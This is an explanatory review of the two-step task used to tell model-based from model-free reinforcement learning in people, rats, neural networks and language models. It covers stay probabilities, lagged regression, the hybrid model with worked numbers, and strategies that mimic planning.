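# The two-step task as a test of model-based control in meta-reinforcement-learning agents and language models

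## The two-step task and the question it was designed to answer

The two-step task is a game of repeated choices that psychologists and neuroscientists use to study how people and animals decide. In each round, the player makes a first choice, which leads with some probability to one of two situations, and then a second choice, which may bring a reward. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced the task to distinguish repeating choices that were rewarded in the past from using a model of the world to work out what each choice will lead to. Researchers have since given the task to artificial neural networks and language models, and some of these systems make choices that would suggest planning in a human player.

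### Learning from reward, with and without a model

Reinforcement learning is the study of how a system, called an agent, can learn to choose actions that bring reward. Dolan and Dayan (2013), in *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, list four basic quantities: the states an agent can be in, the actions available in each state, the transitions between states that those actions cause (sometimes only with a certain probability), and the rewards or punishments that come with the states. How much a reward is worth can depend on the agent's condition, as water is worth more to a thirsty animal. The agent has to find a good choice for every state. Many methods do this by estimating the value of each action, which is the total reward the agent can expect to follow from it, including later rewards. For example, turning left at a crossing brings no immediate reward, but it has value if the road leads to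 one.

An agent can arrive at such values with or without a model of its surroundings, and Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, illustrate the difference with a drive to work. A model-free driver rates the left turn at a crossing highly because she has taken it on many mornings and usually arrived on time. Each trip produced a prediction error, the difference between the reward she received and the reward she expected, which raised or lowered her rating slightly. The rating contains no information about the streets themselves. A model-based driver knows that the left turn leads to Cedar Street and that Cedar Street is the fastest way to the office, and she works out the turn's value from those two facts when she reaches the crossing. If the radio reports that road works have closed Cedar Street, the model-based driver takes another route that same morning, while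 the model-free driver keeps turning left until enough bad mornings have lowered her rating.

Model-free learning takes little computation at the moment of choice. Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016), in *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, liken it to reading a number off a table and treat it as an elaborate version of the psychologist Edward Thorndike's law of effect, by which actions that led to reward become more likely. Planning takes more computation, because the tree of possible futures grows with every step the agent looks ahead, but a planner can use a new fact at once. The distinction is not perfectly sharp. Morris and Cushman point out that Q-learning, a standard model-free algorithm, uses its estimates for the next state when it updates the value of an action, which is a minimal kind of looking ahead. But Q-learning keeps no record of which state an action leads to, and the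 two-step task exploits this limitation.

### Goals, habits and outcome devaluation

Psychologists argued over much the same distinction before the mathematics of reinforcement learning existed. The dominant view in the first half of the twentieth century was that reward strengthens a link between a stimulus and a response. Edward Tolman thought that rats learn something more like a map. Part of the evidence came from rats that had wandered through a maze without finding food. Dolan and Dayan recount that these rats later learned the way to a reward faster than rats new to the maze, so they had learned something about the layout without a reward.

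Under Dolan and Dayan's definition, an action is goal-directed if it reflects knowledge of its outcome and the agent wants that outcome when choosing. A habit is a response that past reward has attached to a situation, and it occurs regardless of what the outcome is worth now. A rat pressing a lever for food looks the same whether the action is goal-directed or habitual.

Outcome devaluation is the standard test of whether an action is goal-directed or habitual. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes a version in which a rat first learns to press a lever for food pellets. The experimenter then gives it pellets without the lever, paired with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes it sick and averse to the taste. Finally, the rat can press the lever again, but no pellets come. If it presses less than control rats, which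 received the same pellets and injections on separate days, it had been pressing to get the pellets. If it keeps pressing for food it would refuse to eat, it had been pressing out of habit. The last stage omits pellets because a rat that got one after each press could learn to press less from the bad outcome itself, which even a purely model-free learner can do.

Experimenters vary the procedure. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes a design with two levers, each yielding a different flavour of pellet, in which the experimenter spoils only one flavour. A general loss of appetite would reduce pressing on both levers, so a drop on one alone suggests the animal knows which lever yields which flavour. Experimenters can also make a food less desirable by feeding the animal its fill of it. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice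 had 45 minutes before the test with either the flavour they had been working for or a different one. After limited training, they pressed less if they had been given the flavour they had worked for.

Long practice can turn an action into a habit, but the amount of practice doesn't reliably predict when this happens. Bouton reports that rats with continuous access to a lever can form a habit after about 360 pairings of press and pellet, whereas rats that could earn pellets only during a 30-second tone still responded to devaluation after roughly 1,054. When he and his colleagues ensured that every tone brought at least one pellet, a habit formed. Finding out whether a behaviour is goal-directed therefore requires changing the value of the outcome and seeing whether the behaviour changes, because neither the behaviour's appearance nor the length of training is enough to tell.

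Theorists linked goal-directed and habitual behavior to model-based and model-free control because the two distinctions match on this test. A model-based planner uses the outcome's current value and stops pressing at once, while a stored model-free value does not change. According to *Devaluation and sequential decisions*, model-based choices are goal-directed by definition in Dolan and Dayan's framework, so that half of the match is as much a choice of terminology as a discovery. Morris and Cushman acknowledge that the other half, between habit and model-free learning, has critics.

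### Why one devaluation test was not enough

A devaluation experiment yields very little data per subject. The outcome is devalued only once, and the test that follows has to be short because subjects respond less and less when they aren't rewarded. One human experiment in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* used electric shocks as outcomes and devalued one of them by disconnecting the electrodes on one wrist. The test had nine trials, three for each stimulus. Akam and colleagues explain that neuroscientists wanted large sets of decisions in which the quantities behind each choice vary by degrees, while still being able to separate planning from stored value as devaluation does.

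Daw and colleagues also wanted to examine the common assumption that model-free and model-based learning run side by side in separate brain systems, and that prediction errors in the ventral striatum, a region deep in the forebrain, belong to the model-free one. Almost nobody had looked for both kinds of learning at the same time in the same people. Gläscher and colleagues had come closest, with a task that taught participants the transitions beforehand and then told them the rewards. Good choices at the start could only come from a model, but according to Dolan and Dayan, the advantage of using the model over stored values shrank quickly. A scanner study needed the two kinds of learning to stay in balance for about an hour of choices, so participants had to have something new to learn on every trial.

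### The design of 2011

Seventeen healthy adults each played 201 trials, in three blocks of 67. On every trial, the participant first had two seconds to choose between two options, each marked with a Tibetan character that was meaningless in the task. The choice led to one of two second-stage states, which differed in colour. Each option led to its own state 70% of the time (the common transition) and to the other option's state 30% of the time (the rare transition), and these probabilities never changed. In the second-stage state, the participant chose again between two options and saw either a pound coin or a zero. The experimenters paid participants a fifth of their winnings.

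All the learning concerned the four second-stage options, each of which had its own probability of reward. After every trial, the computer changed each probability by a small random amount drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.025, with reflecting boundaries at 0.25 and 0.75. An option that was rewarded often early on could be among the worst a hundred trials later. Daw and colleagues told participants in advance that the reward probabilities would change, that the transition probabilities would not, and that each first-stage option led mainly to one of the two second-stage states, but not which option led to which. Participants also completed 50 practice trials with other symbols beforehand.

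The task distinguishes model-free from model-based learners by what they tend to choose after a rare transition. Suppose first-stage option A usually leads to a pink state and option B to a blue one. A player picks A, but a rare transition takes her to blue, where she picks an option and wins a coin. If she is a model-free learner that credits the first choice with the final reward, her value for A rises and she becomes more likely to pick A again. If she is model-based, she uses the coin to update her estimate of the blue state. Suppose her estimate of the best option in blue rises by 0.10. Her value for B, which leads to blue 70% of the time, then rises by 0.07, while her value for A rises by only 0.03. She therefore becomes more likely to switch to B, even though she just won after choosing A.

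If a rare transition is followed by a zero, both reactions reverse. The model-free learner lowers its value for A, while the planner lowers its value for blue, which makes it more likely to choose A again. After a common transition, both learners adjust their preference for the chosen option in the same direction. The 30% of trials with a rare transition therefore distinguish the two learners, and they occur throughout the game.

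Later simulations showed that planning brings almost no extra reward in the original two-step task. Akam and colleagues simulated both kinds of learner with their settings tuned for maximum reward. The model-based agent was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and the model-free agent on 55.8%, compared with 50% for random choice at both stages. Kool and colleagues also found no appreciable gain from planning across a wide range of settings. Greater reward therefore doesn't explain why people plan in this task, and an artificial agent that learns from reward alone has almost no incentive to become a planner.

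### What people did

The participants' choices showed signs of both model-free and model-based learning. They tended to repeat a rewarded first-stage choice after both common and rare transitions, as a model-free learner would. But the effect of reward also depended on which transition had occurred, and this requires some knowledge of the task's structure. The effect of reward was positive in 14 of the 17 participants, its dependence on transition was positive in 10, and seven participants showed both effects. When Daw and colleagues fitted a hybrid model that blends the values of a model-free and a model-based learner, the median weight on the model-based values was 0.39, and the middle half of the participants had weights between 0.29 and 0.59.

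The scans went against the expectation that the ventral striatum belonged to a separate model-free system, whose prediction errors would not depend on the transition structure. Adding model-based predictions to the analysis improved the fit to the signal there, and people whose choices leaned more towards planning had a larger model-based component in the right ventral striatum. Daw and colleagues took this as evidence against a self-contained model-free learner and suggested that a planner might help to train the model-free system. They cautioned that a signal based on blood oxygen mixes several causes, so they could not identify it with the chemical messenger dopamine.

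That finding is now disputed, and so is the idea that people's choices mix model-based and model-free learning. Hare and Feher da Silva (2020), in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, found that people who received more detailed instructions made mainly model-based choices, with little or no simple model-free influence. They had not set out to show this. According to *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, an earlier group of participants had produced results that fitted neither kind of learning, so the researchers replaced the abstract symbols and numbers with a story about causes and effects in a physical system, and the signs of model-free learning disappeared. They argue that a person who plans with a mistaken model of the task can appear to combine both kinds of learning. If they are right, 0.39 describes how well a certain blend of equations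 fits the data and does not necessarily measure how much a person relies on either mechanism.

Recordings from single neurons in monkeys offer some support for both kinds of computation. *Neural signatures of model-based and model-free reinforcement learning* reports recordings from two macaques playing a variant of the task. Neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a frontal region, carried the combination of reward, transition and choice that model-based planning needs. Neurons in the caudate and the putamen, both parts of the striatum, responded to current and previous rewards with opposite signs, as a model-free prediction error would. But the caudate also showed signs of model-based computation, because its estimates of the options' values flipped when a rare transition occurred.

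### From people to networks and language models

Devaluing a food reward requires an animal that can feel hungry and sick, whereas the two-step task requires only the ability to choose between two options and register what follows. Researchers can therefore give the task to a recurrent network as a stream of numbers or describe it to a language model in a paragraph. They can then compare the results with the pattern found in humans, but the interpretation of the human pattern is harder to carry over to these systems.

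*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) applies the interpretation to Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices from psychology experiments. On this account, any agent that performs the task must have at least three components: a mechanism that learns step by step from feedback, one that evaluates actions through the transition structure, and a memory that holds information between the first decision and the outcome. This fairly describes a human player who plans, but the choices alone don't require all three components. Akam and colleagues built simulated agents that never plan ahead and still produce the pattern that researchers read as model-based. A network or language model that produces this pattern therefore may or may not have all three components.

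Even if an agent plans, its action is goal-directed by definition only if it also wants the outcome when it chooses. The two-step task is a weaker test of this than the rat experiment it grew out of. Daw and colleagues saw the drifting reward probabilities as a continuous form of devaluation, in which a second-stage state loses value and the experimenter watches whether the player stops choosing the option that leads there. But only the chance of winning a coin changes during the task, while the coin's value stays the same. A system could therefore track those chances perfectly and still keep working for coins that had become worthless, and the standard task would not reveal it.

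## How model-based and model-free choice are measured

Researchers measure planning in the two-step task in three ways. They count how often a player repeats a first-stage choice after each kind of trial, run a regression on the events of several earlier trials, or fit a learning model to the whole sequence of choices. All three methods use the same record of each trial's first choice, the state it led to and the outcome. They can still lead to different conclusions about the same player, and in some versions of the task, counting repeated choices makes a purely model-free learner look like a planner.

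### Stay probabilities

The simplest method sorts trials into four groups, by whether the transition was common or rare and whether the trial was rewarded. For each group, the researcher calculates the stay probability, which is the fraction of trials after which the player repeated its first-stage choice. Reward raises a planner's stay probability after a common transition and lowers it after a rare one. This crossing pattern is the model-based signature. For a model-free learner that credits its first choice directly, the stay probability depends only on reward.

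A logistic regression turns the four fractions into coefficients. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, write it as follows (with *b* for the coefficients):

p(stay) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b₀ + b₁·R + b₂·T + b₃·R·T)))

R is +1 after a reward and −1 after no reward, and T is +1 after a common transition and −1 after a rare one. The product R·T is +1 on exactly the trials after which a planner tends to stay, so a positive b₃ is the signature of model-based choice. The coefficient b₁ measures the model-free effect of reward. A player who tends to repeat choices regardless of the outcome has a high b₀.

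A nonzero b₂, the coefficient for the transition alone, can come from the reward rates the experimenter picked, even if the player has no preference about transitions. Feher da Silva and Hare simulated planners on a task in which every second-stage option paid out 80% of the time, and these planners stayed less often after common transitions than after rare ones. When rewards are frequent, a zero is a bigger surprise than a reward. If a planner values both states at 0.8 and corrects half of each prediction error, a reward raises a state's value by 0.1 and a zero lowers it by 0.4. A zero after a common transition mainly lowers the value of the option the planner has just chosen, while a zero after a rare transition mainly lowers the value of the other option, so the planner stays. The effect reverses when the values of the two states add up to less than one.

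### Regression on earlier trials

Stay probabilities use only the previous trial, although model-based and model-free learners both build up their values over many trials. A lagged regression also includes earlier trials. Miller, Botvinick and Brody (2017) used one to analyse rats' choices in *Dorsal hippocampus contributes to model-based planning*. They had adapted the task for rats so that each session yielded many planned choices. In this version, the common transition occurs 80% of the time and the rat makes no choice at the second stage.

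The regression predicts the present choice between, say, a left and a right port:

ln(p(left) / p(right)) = c + Σₙ [k₁(n)·CR(t−n) + k₂(n)·CN(t−n) + k₃(n)·RR(t−n) + k₄(n)·RN(t−n)]

The four variables represent the four kinds of trial: common and rewarded (CR), common and not rewarded (CN), rare and rewarded (RR), and rare and not rewarded (RN). For example, if the trial n steps back was common and rewarded, CR is +1 if the rat went left and −1 if it went right, and the other three variables are 0. A positive weight k₁(3) means the rat tends to repeat a choice that led to a rewarded common transition three trials ago.

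Akam and colleagues ran a similar regression on simulated agents to see how the weights differ between strategies. For a model-free learner that credits reward directly to the first choice, reward predicts repetition after either transition, and the weights shrink smoothly for earlier trials. For a planner, the weights are positive for rewarded common and unrewarded rare trials and negative for the other two, and they shrink just as smoothly. A fixed rule that uses only the last trial produces weights only at the first lag, which stay probabilities cannot show.

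A later rat study, *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022), summarizes the weights in a few indices. The planning index adds the weights for rewarded common and unrewarded rare trials and subtracts the weights for the other two trial types. The "stay" index is the sum of all the weights. In all 19 rats both indices were large and positive, while the indices for simpler patterns, such as staying after any win and switching after any loss, were small and differed in sign from rat to rat. The method is appealing because it describes the choices without assuming a theory of how the rat learned, but for the same reason it doesn't identify the computation that produced them.

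### The hybrid model

The third method does assume a theory. Researchers specify how a mixture of the two learners would choose, then look for the mixture that best matches the player's choices. The version below follows Kool and colleagues and is close to the 2011 original.

Both learners share the same values at the second stage, since there is nothing left to plan there. If the player chooses option c in state s and receives r (1 for a reward, 0 for none), the value of that option moves towards the outcome:

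Q(s,c) ← Q(s,c) + α·(r − Q(s,c))

The learning rate α is the share of the prediction error that the learner adds to its old value. The model-free value of the first-stage choice, here A, changes in two steps:

Q_MF(A) ← Q_MF(A) + α·(Q(s,c) − Q_MF(A)) + α·λ·(r − Q(s,c))

Here Q(s,c) is the value of the second-stage option before the reward changed it. The first added term moves A's value towards Q(s,c). The second adds a fraction λ of the difference between the reward and Q(s,c), where λ is the parameter of the eligibility trace (a fading record of which earlier choices should still receive credit). When λ = 1, Q(s,c) cancels out and A's value moves directly towards the reward. When λ = 0, the reward at first changes only the second-stage value, and it affects A's value on later trials when A leads to that option again.

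The model-based value of A comes from looking ahead:

Q_MB(A) = P(a|A)·V(a) + P(b|A)·V(b)

P(a|A) is the probability that A leads to state a, and V(a) is the value of the best option there. The planner recomputes this sum at every choice. The mixing weight w then blends the two values:

Q(A) = w·Q_MB(A) + (1−w)·Q_MF(A)

Finally, a softmax rule turns values into probabilities of choice:

p(A) = exp(β·[Q(A) + π·rep(A)]) / (exp(β·[Q(A) + π·rep(A)]) + exp(β·[Q(B) + π·rep(B)]))

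The inverse temperature β sets how closely choices follow values, from random choice at 0 to almost always taking the higher-valued option when β is high. The term rep(A) is 1 if the player chose A on the previous trial and 0 otherwise, so a positive π adds a bonus for repeating a choice regardless of how it turned out, a tendency psychologists call perseveration. Kool and colleagues also added a bonus for pressing the same key again, because the options in their experiment could swap sides.

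To fit the model, a computer searches for the values of α, λ, β, π and w that make the player's choices most probable. The search can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so Kool and colleagues restarted it 25 times for each participant. They also used weak prior assumptions to discourage implausible values of β and the two repetition terms.

### One trial in numbers

Suppose common transitions occur 80% of the time, each second-stage state has one option, and all values start at 0.5. The learning rate is 0.5, λ is 1, β is 5, and there is no perseveration. The player chooses A, reaches state b through a rare transition, and receives a reward.

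The model-free learner moves its value for A halfway from 0.50 to 1, to 0.75, and leaves B at 0.50. The planner makes the same update to state b, which rises to 0.75 while state a stays at 0.50. It then weights the state values by the transition probabilities, so A is worth 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.55 and B is worth 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.70. Under the softmax, the model-free learner, which values A 0.25 above B, stays with A with probability 0.78. The planner, which values A 0.15 below B, stays with probability 0.32. A player with w = 0.5 averages the two sets of values, which gives 0.65 for A and 0.60 for B, and stays with probability 0.56.

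The same arithmetic gives the stay probabilities after the other three kinds of trial:

| Player | Reward, common | Reward, rare | No reward, common | No reward, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model-free (w = 0) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Mixed (w = 0.5) | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Model-based (w = 1) | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.68 |

These figures depend on the other settings as well as on w. With λ = 0, the model-free value of A would not have changed on this first trial, because the option it led to had the same value as A, and the stay probability would be 0.50. Perseveration matters even more. The median π among Kool and colleagues' participants on the original task was 0.21. Giving the pure planner that much perseveration raises its stay probability after a rewarded rare transition from 0.32 to 0.57. A player who stays more than half the time after such a trial may therefore still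 be planning, so the evidence for planning has to come from the differences between the columns.

### How a model-free learner can show the signature

The worked trial began with A and B at equal values. In actual play their values usually differ, and Akam and colleagues showed that this alone can produce the model-based signature. They simulated a model-free learner with λ = 1 on a reduced version of the task, for ten sessions of 10,000 trials. Common transitions had a probability of 0.8, and each second-stage state had a single option. The two states paid out with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, which swapped every 50 trials. Although this learner does not use transitions, its stay probabilities showed a clear interaction of reward and transition over a wide range of settings.

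If the learner values one option far above the other before it chooses, it has usually had good evidence and will probably choose correctly, meaning it picks the option that commonly leads to the richer state. It errs more often when the two values are close.

A correct choice also changes which outcomes are likely. Suppose state a is currently the richer one, so that A is correct. A player who picks A gets a rewarded common transition 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and an unrewarded rare one 16% of the time (0.2 × 0.8). A planner stays after both kinds of trial, which together make up 80% of trials when the player picks A but only 20% when the player picks B. So they mostly occur when the learner picks an option that it already strongly preferred and tends to repeat anyway.

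For the learner from the worked trial, if A starts at 0.7 and B at 0.3, a reward raises A to 0.85 and the stay probability to 0.94, compared with 0.78 from an equal start. The transition does not affect either probability. But the unequal start occurs more often among rewarded common trials than among rewarded rare ones, so the average stay probability is higher for common trials.

In the original task, the simulated learner also showed a significant interaction, but it was very small, and Akam and colleagues don't think it undermines the human results obtained with stay probabilities. The richer state in that task is only slightly richer, and transitions are noisier, so the learner's values are a weaker guide to which choice is correct. The effect becomes a problem in versions that increase the contrast between good and bad options, as experimenters tend to do for animals.

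They correct for this by adding one more predictor to the regression, a remedy they credit to Smittenaar and colleagues. The predictor is +0.5 if the last choice was correct and −0.5 if it was not, and it accounts for the tendency to repeat correct choices. Adding it eliminated the interaction for the model-free learner. The planner's interaction remained but shrank by about a third (32.3%), because part of it had also come from the planner's starting values.

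The correction works less well when reward probabilities drift. In a version of the reduced task where they drifted between 0 and 1, the model-free learner still showed a smaller but significant interaction. A yes-or-no predictor treats a choice as equally correct whether the better state's reward probability is higher by 0.02 or by 0.9, while the learner's values depend on the size of that difference. Akam and colleagues replaced the predictor with the actual difference in reward probability, and the interaction disappeared. In either form, the added predictor correlates with the interaction it is meant to correct, so a small data set may not separate the two reliably.

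Feher da Silva and Hare describe the same problem in a task where the reward probability is always 80% in one state and 20% in the other. Fixing both at 50% restored the usual model-free pattern, so the problem came from the inequality between the states, not the lack of drift. They propose two different control variables: the first-stage option the player chose and the state it reached. The second is needed only for learners with λ below 1. These controls suit a task in which the same option stays better throughout. If the better option keeps changing, a fixed adjustment for one option can't account for the changes, and the "correct" predictor is the more natural choice.

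The lagged regression is less exposed to this problem. Miller, Brody and Botvinick, in *Identifying Model-Based and Model-Free Patterns in Behavior on Multi-Step Tasks*, also concluded from simulations that the usual analyses may be confounded, and they introduced a new technique that has fewer such problems. A learner's values at the start of a trial come from the rewards of earlier trials, so a regression that includes those trials is less likely to misattribute their effects to the last transition.

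A planner can also be mistaken for an agent that does not plan. The standard planner knows the transition probabilities, but Akam and colleagues also simulated one that estimated them as it played. It looked like the standard planner when it updated its estimates slowly, but when the latest transition dominated the estimates, the separate effects of reward and transition became much larger than their interaction. An agent that plans on every trial can therefore score low on the usual measure of planning if its model of the task is unstable. This matters for any player, human or artificial, that has to learn the transitions.

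### Making planning pay

In the original task, the first choice has little effect on reward, and a planner earns no more than a model-free learner. Two reward probabilities drawn at random between 0.25 and 0.75 differ by about 0.17 on average. Choosing the right first-stage option raises the chance of reaching the better state from 30% to 70%. With an average difference between the states, that raises the chance of reward by less than 7 percentage points. In simulations by Akam and colleagues, neither the planner nor the model-free learner did significantly better than an agent that chose at random at the first stage and learned only at the second.

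In the reduced task, the right choice is rewarded 68% of the time and the wrong one 32%, a difference of 36 percentage points. The planner earned a reward on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%, compared with 50% for random play. A player who always knew which state was richer would do better still. The planner achieved over four-fifths of that player's gain over random play, and the model-free learner about half. The change that makes planning worthwhile also strengthens the false signature of model-based control in a model-free learner.

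Kool and colleagues looked for the features of the original task that keep the benefit so small. They simulated players with 11 settings of w between 0 and 1 and measured how reward rose with w across many learning rates and inverse temperatures. They identified five features:

- The reward probabilities are too similar. Widening the range to between 0 and 1 doubles the average difference.
- They drift too slowly, so a model-free learner has time to catch up. Very fast drift is no better, because then there is nothing stable to learn.
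- Rare transitions send the planner to the wrong state on 30% of trials.
- With two options in each state, both states usually contain a fairly good one. In their simulations of a wider, faster-drifting task, the best options of the two states differed by 0.27 on average, compared with 0.33 between two single options.
- A win or a zero carries little information about an option's worth. A payoff in points reveals it at once.

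Making any one of the five changes alone did little to strengthen the link between planning and reward. Among all 32 combinations, the link was by far the strongest with all five changes, roughly 230 times as strong as in the original task.

Their new task removes rare transitions, so it must distinguish the learners differently. Each trial starts in one of two first-stage states, each with its own pair of spaceships. In both pairs, one ship always flies to the red planet and the other to the purple one. A single alien on each planet gives between −4 and +5 points, and the amount drifts from trial to trial. After a good payoff on the red planet, a model-based learner tends to choose the ship that goes there from either starting state. A model-free learner has learned only about the ship it took and has to learn about the other pair separately.

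Kool and colleagues recruited 406 people online for 125 trials of either the new task or the original, and analysed data from 381 of them. In the new task, people with a higher fitted w earned more (a correlation of 0.55), while in the original the correlation was 0.10 and not significant. The median w was also higher in the new task (0.48) than in the original (0.27). They take this as a sign that people plan more when planning earns them more, although they concede that the new task's deterministic transitions or negative payoffs might have prompted more planning by themselves.

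Stay probabilities don't easily separate planning from model-free choice in the new task. A purely model-free player also becomes more likely to return to a planet after a reward from the other starting state, because a good payoff usually comes in the middle of a run of good payoffs, during which the player has learned to favour both ships that go there. This is another form of the starting-value problem, and it means the evidence for planning comes almost entirely from the fitted w. There is reason to doubt that evidence too, because after a reward, people in the new task returned to the same planet even less often than the model predicts for a pure model-free learner, although their fitted w indicated a good deal of planning.

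### How reliable is the mixing weight?

One check on w is to simulate players whose true w is known and see whether the fitting procedure recovers it. Kool and colleagues did this with 200 simulated players on their new task, and the true and fitted values correlated at 0.68. That correlation is strong for a group comparison but modest for a single player, since the fitted values account for less than half of the variation in the true ones (0.68² ≈ 0.46). The check also doesn't measure test–retest reliability, which is whether a person who plays twice would get a similar w both times. Even if the fitting is perfect, a person's strategy may change between sessions. Feher da Silva and Hare advise repeating the recovery check for every new version of the task, because fitted models don't separate the two learners equally well in all versions.

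The recovery test also assumes that the player is a mixture of the two learners, and the evidence for this in human data is weaker than the mixture model's wide use suggests. For the original task, Kool and colleagues compared the mixture with a purely model-free model on two standard criteria that reward good fit and penalise extra parameters. The mixture scored better on one criterion, and the model-free model scored better on the other, which penalises parameters more heavily. They kept the mixture, partly for consistency with earlier research and partly because the model-free model has no w to correlate with reward. In the new task, the mixture scored better on both criteria.

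Kwon, Seo and Lee (2026), in *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models*, compared models on a larger human dataset of 548 people who each played 200 trials. They fitted each model to the first half of a person's trials and scored it on the second half, where a lower score is better. On people held back for the final test, a model-free model scored 257.9 and the hybrid 255.2. They then ran an automated search in which a language model wrote and revised candidate models. Searches that started from either of the two standard models produced models that scored about 221 on average. The baselines were simplified versions of the 2011 models, which may explain some of this gap. Even so, the improvement from the hybrid to the new models is more than ten times the improvement from model-free to hybrid, so the equations that define w seem to leave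 out much of what people do in this task.

Miller and colleagues found that a combination of planning, perseveration, a side bias and a reaction to rare transitions described the choices of their 19 rats well, and that adding model-free learning didn't improve the fit. A weight for mixing model-based and model-free control would therefore be of little use in describing those rats.

Shortage of data is a much smaller obstacle with artificial agents, because an experimenter can run them for as many trials as the fit requires. More trials make the estimate of w more precise, but they don't help if the agent learns in a way that is neither model-based nor model-free, because the fitting procedure still returns a number between 0 and 1.

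## Strategies that look model-based without planning ahead

An agent can show the model-based signature without predicting which state its choice will lead to. In the two-step task, a reward in state a suggests that A is now the better first-stage option, and a reward in state b suggests that B is. Akam and colleagues simulated two agents that use this pattern. The reward-as-cue agent reacts only to the last trial, while the latent-state agent builds up a belief over many trials, which makes it much harder to distinguish from a planner.

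### Reacting to the last trial

The reward-as-cue agent uses the end of one trial as a signal for the next, much as a driver uses a traffic light. It remembers which second-stage state it reached and whether it won, and it follows a rule with four lines:

| End of the last trial | Next choice | If the last choice was A | If the last choice was B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in a | A | Stay (common) | Switch (rare) |
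| No reward in a | B | Switch (common) | Stay (rare) |
| Reward in b | B | Switch (rare) | Stay (common) |
| No reward in b | A | Stay (rare) | Switch (common) |

The rule uses only the first two columns, which include neither the transition nor the agent's last choice. Yet an agent that follows the rule without error always stays after a rewarded common or an unrewarded rare transition, and always switches after the other two kinds of trial. This is the pure model-based signature. Adding a predictor for correct choices doesn't help, because the agent's next choice does depend on the combination of reward and transition.

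Model-free learning can acquire this rule if the agent's memory includes the last trial. An ordinary model-free learner keeps one value for A and one for B. The reward-as-cue agent keeps a separate pair of values for each of the four endings, so it has eight values in all. After each trial, it moves the value it has just used towards the reward:

Q(ending, choice) ← Q(ending, choice) + α·(r − Q(ending, choice))

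In the reduced task, the two states swap reward probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 every 50 trials. If the agent is still choosing at random and has just won in a, the chance that a will be the richer state on the next trial is about 0.79. Choosing A wins 68% of the time if a is richer and 32% of the time if it isn't, so after a win in a, the value of A settles near 0.60 and the value of B near 0.40. Neither value has to change when the states swap, as long as the agent learns slowly enough to average over several blocks. When Akam and colleagues fitted the agent to a planner's choices, the best-fitting learning rate was about 0.003.

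An agent that has learned the rule also wins more often than an ordinary model-free learner. While a is the state more likely to be rewarded, a visit to a ends in a reward 80% of the time, and a visit to b ends without one 80% of the time. Both outcomes lead the agent to choose A. It therefore makes the correct choice on 80% of trials, except on the first trial after a swap, and wins about 60% of the time. In the simulations, the rule beat the standard model-free learners, the better-known of which won 59.4% of the time. The advantage is small, but training on reward alone can therefore favour the rule.

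A lagged regression, which predicts each choice from earlier trials, identifies the strategy because only the last trial has any weight. A planner's choices would also depend on older trials. Even with the highest possible learning rate, it would remember the latest outcome in each state, and the outcome for the state it did not just visit would come from an older trial.

### Inferring which state is richer

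The latent-state agent assumes that the task is always in one of two hidden conditions. In one condition, a gives a reward with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. In the other, the probabilities are reversed. The agent infers the current condition from where it receives rewards. After every trial, it updates its belief using Bayes' rule, then allows for a small chance that the condition has reversed.

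Let p be the agent's probability that b is the richer state. After a reward in b, the two steps are:

p′ = 0.8·p / (0.8·p + 0.2·(1 − p))

p″ = (1 − ω)·p′ + ω·(1 − p′)

Here ω is the chance of a reversal between two trials. A zero in a changes the belief by the same amount as a reward in b, since each has a probability of 0.8 if b is richer and 0.2 if a is richer. For a zero in b or a reward in a, the 0.8 and the 0.2 in the first formula swap. The formulas don't include the transition probabilities, because a rare transition is equally likely in both conditions and so gives no evidence about which one holds.

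A fixed rule turns the belief into a choice. If b is more likely to be the richer state, the agent chooses B with probability 1 − ε and A with probability ε, where ε is an error rate. If a is more likely, the probabilities swap. Akam and colleagues hard-coded this rule and did not simulate how an agent might learn it.

Suppose the agent chooses A, a rare transition takes it to b, and it wins. This kind of trial separates model-free learners from planners. If the agent started with an even belief (p = 0.5) and ω is 0.025 (a reversal every 40 trials on average), Bayes' rule raises the probability that b is richer to 0.8, and the chance of a reversal lowers it to 0.785. The expected reward in b is then 0.785 × 0.8 + 0.215 × 0.2 = 0.67. The expected reward in a falls from 0.5 to 0.785 × 0.2 + 0.215 × 0.8 = 0.33, even though the agent did not visit a.

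A planner with separate state values and a learning rate of 0.5 would raise b to 0.75 but leave a at 0.5, because it has learned nothing new about a. Both agents now favour B, so their next choices look alike. The same happens after a zero in a:

| Last trial, from an even start | Latent-state agent expects in a and b | Planner expects in a and b |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in b | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.50 and 0.75 |
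| No reward in a | 0.33 and 0.67 | 0.25 and 0.50 |

The planner's estimates differ between the two rows, but b leads a by 0.25 in both, and only this lead affects its first-stage choice. The two agents no longer match once the planner's values for a and b are unequal. If it values b at 0.9 and a at 0.5, a reward in b increases b's lead by only 0.05, while a zero in a increases it by 0.25. The latent-state agent always treats these two outcomes as equally strong evidence for b.

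### Telling a latent-state agent from a planner

Lagged regression does not distinguish the latent-state strategy from planning. The latent-state agent's belief accumulates over trials, so older trials still influence its choices, and their influence fades gradually, as it does for a planner. The regression weights also have the same signs for both agents. The two agents obtain about the same reward, and Akam and colleagues found no significant difference in reward on the reduced task when the agents' settings were tuned to maximize it.

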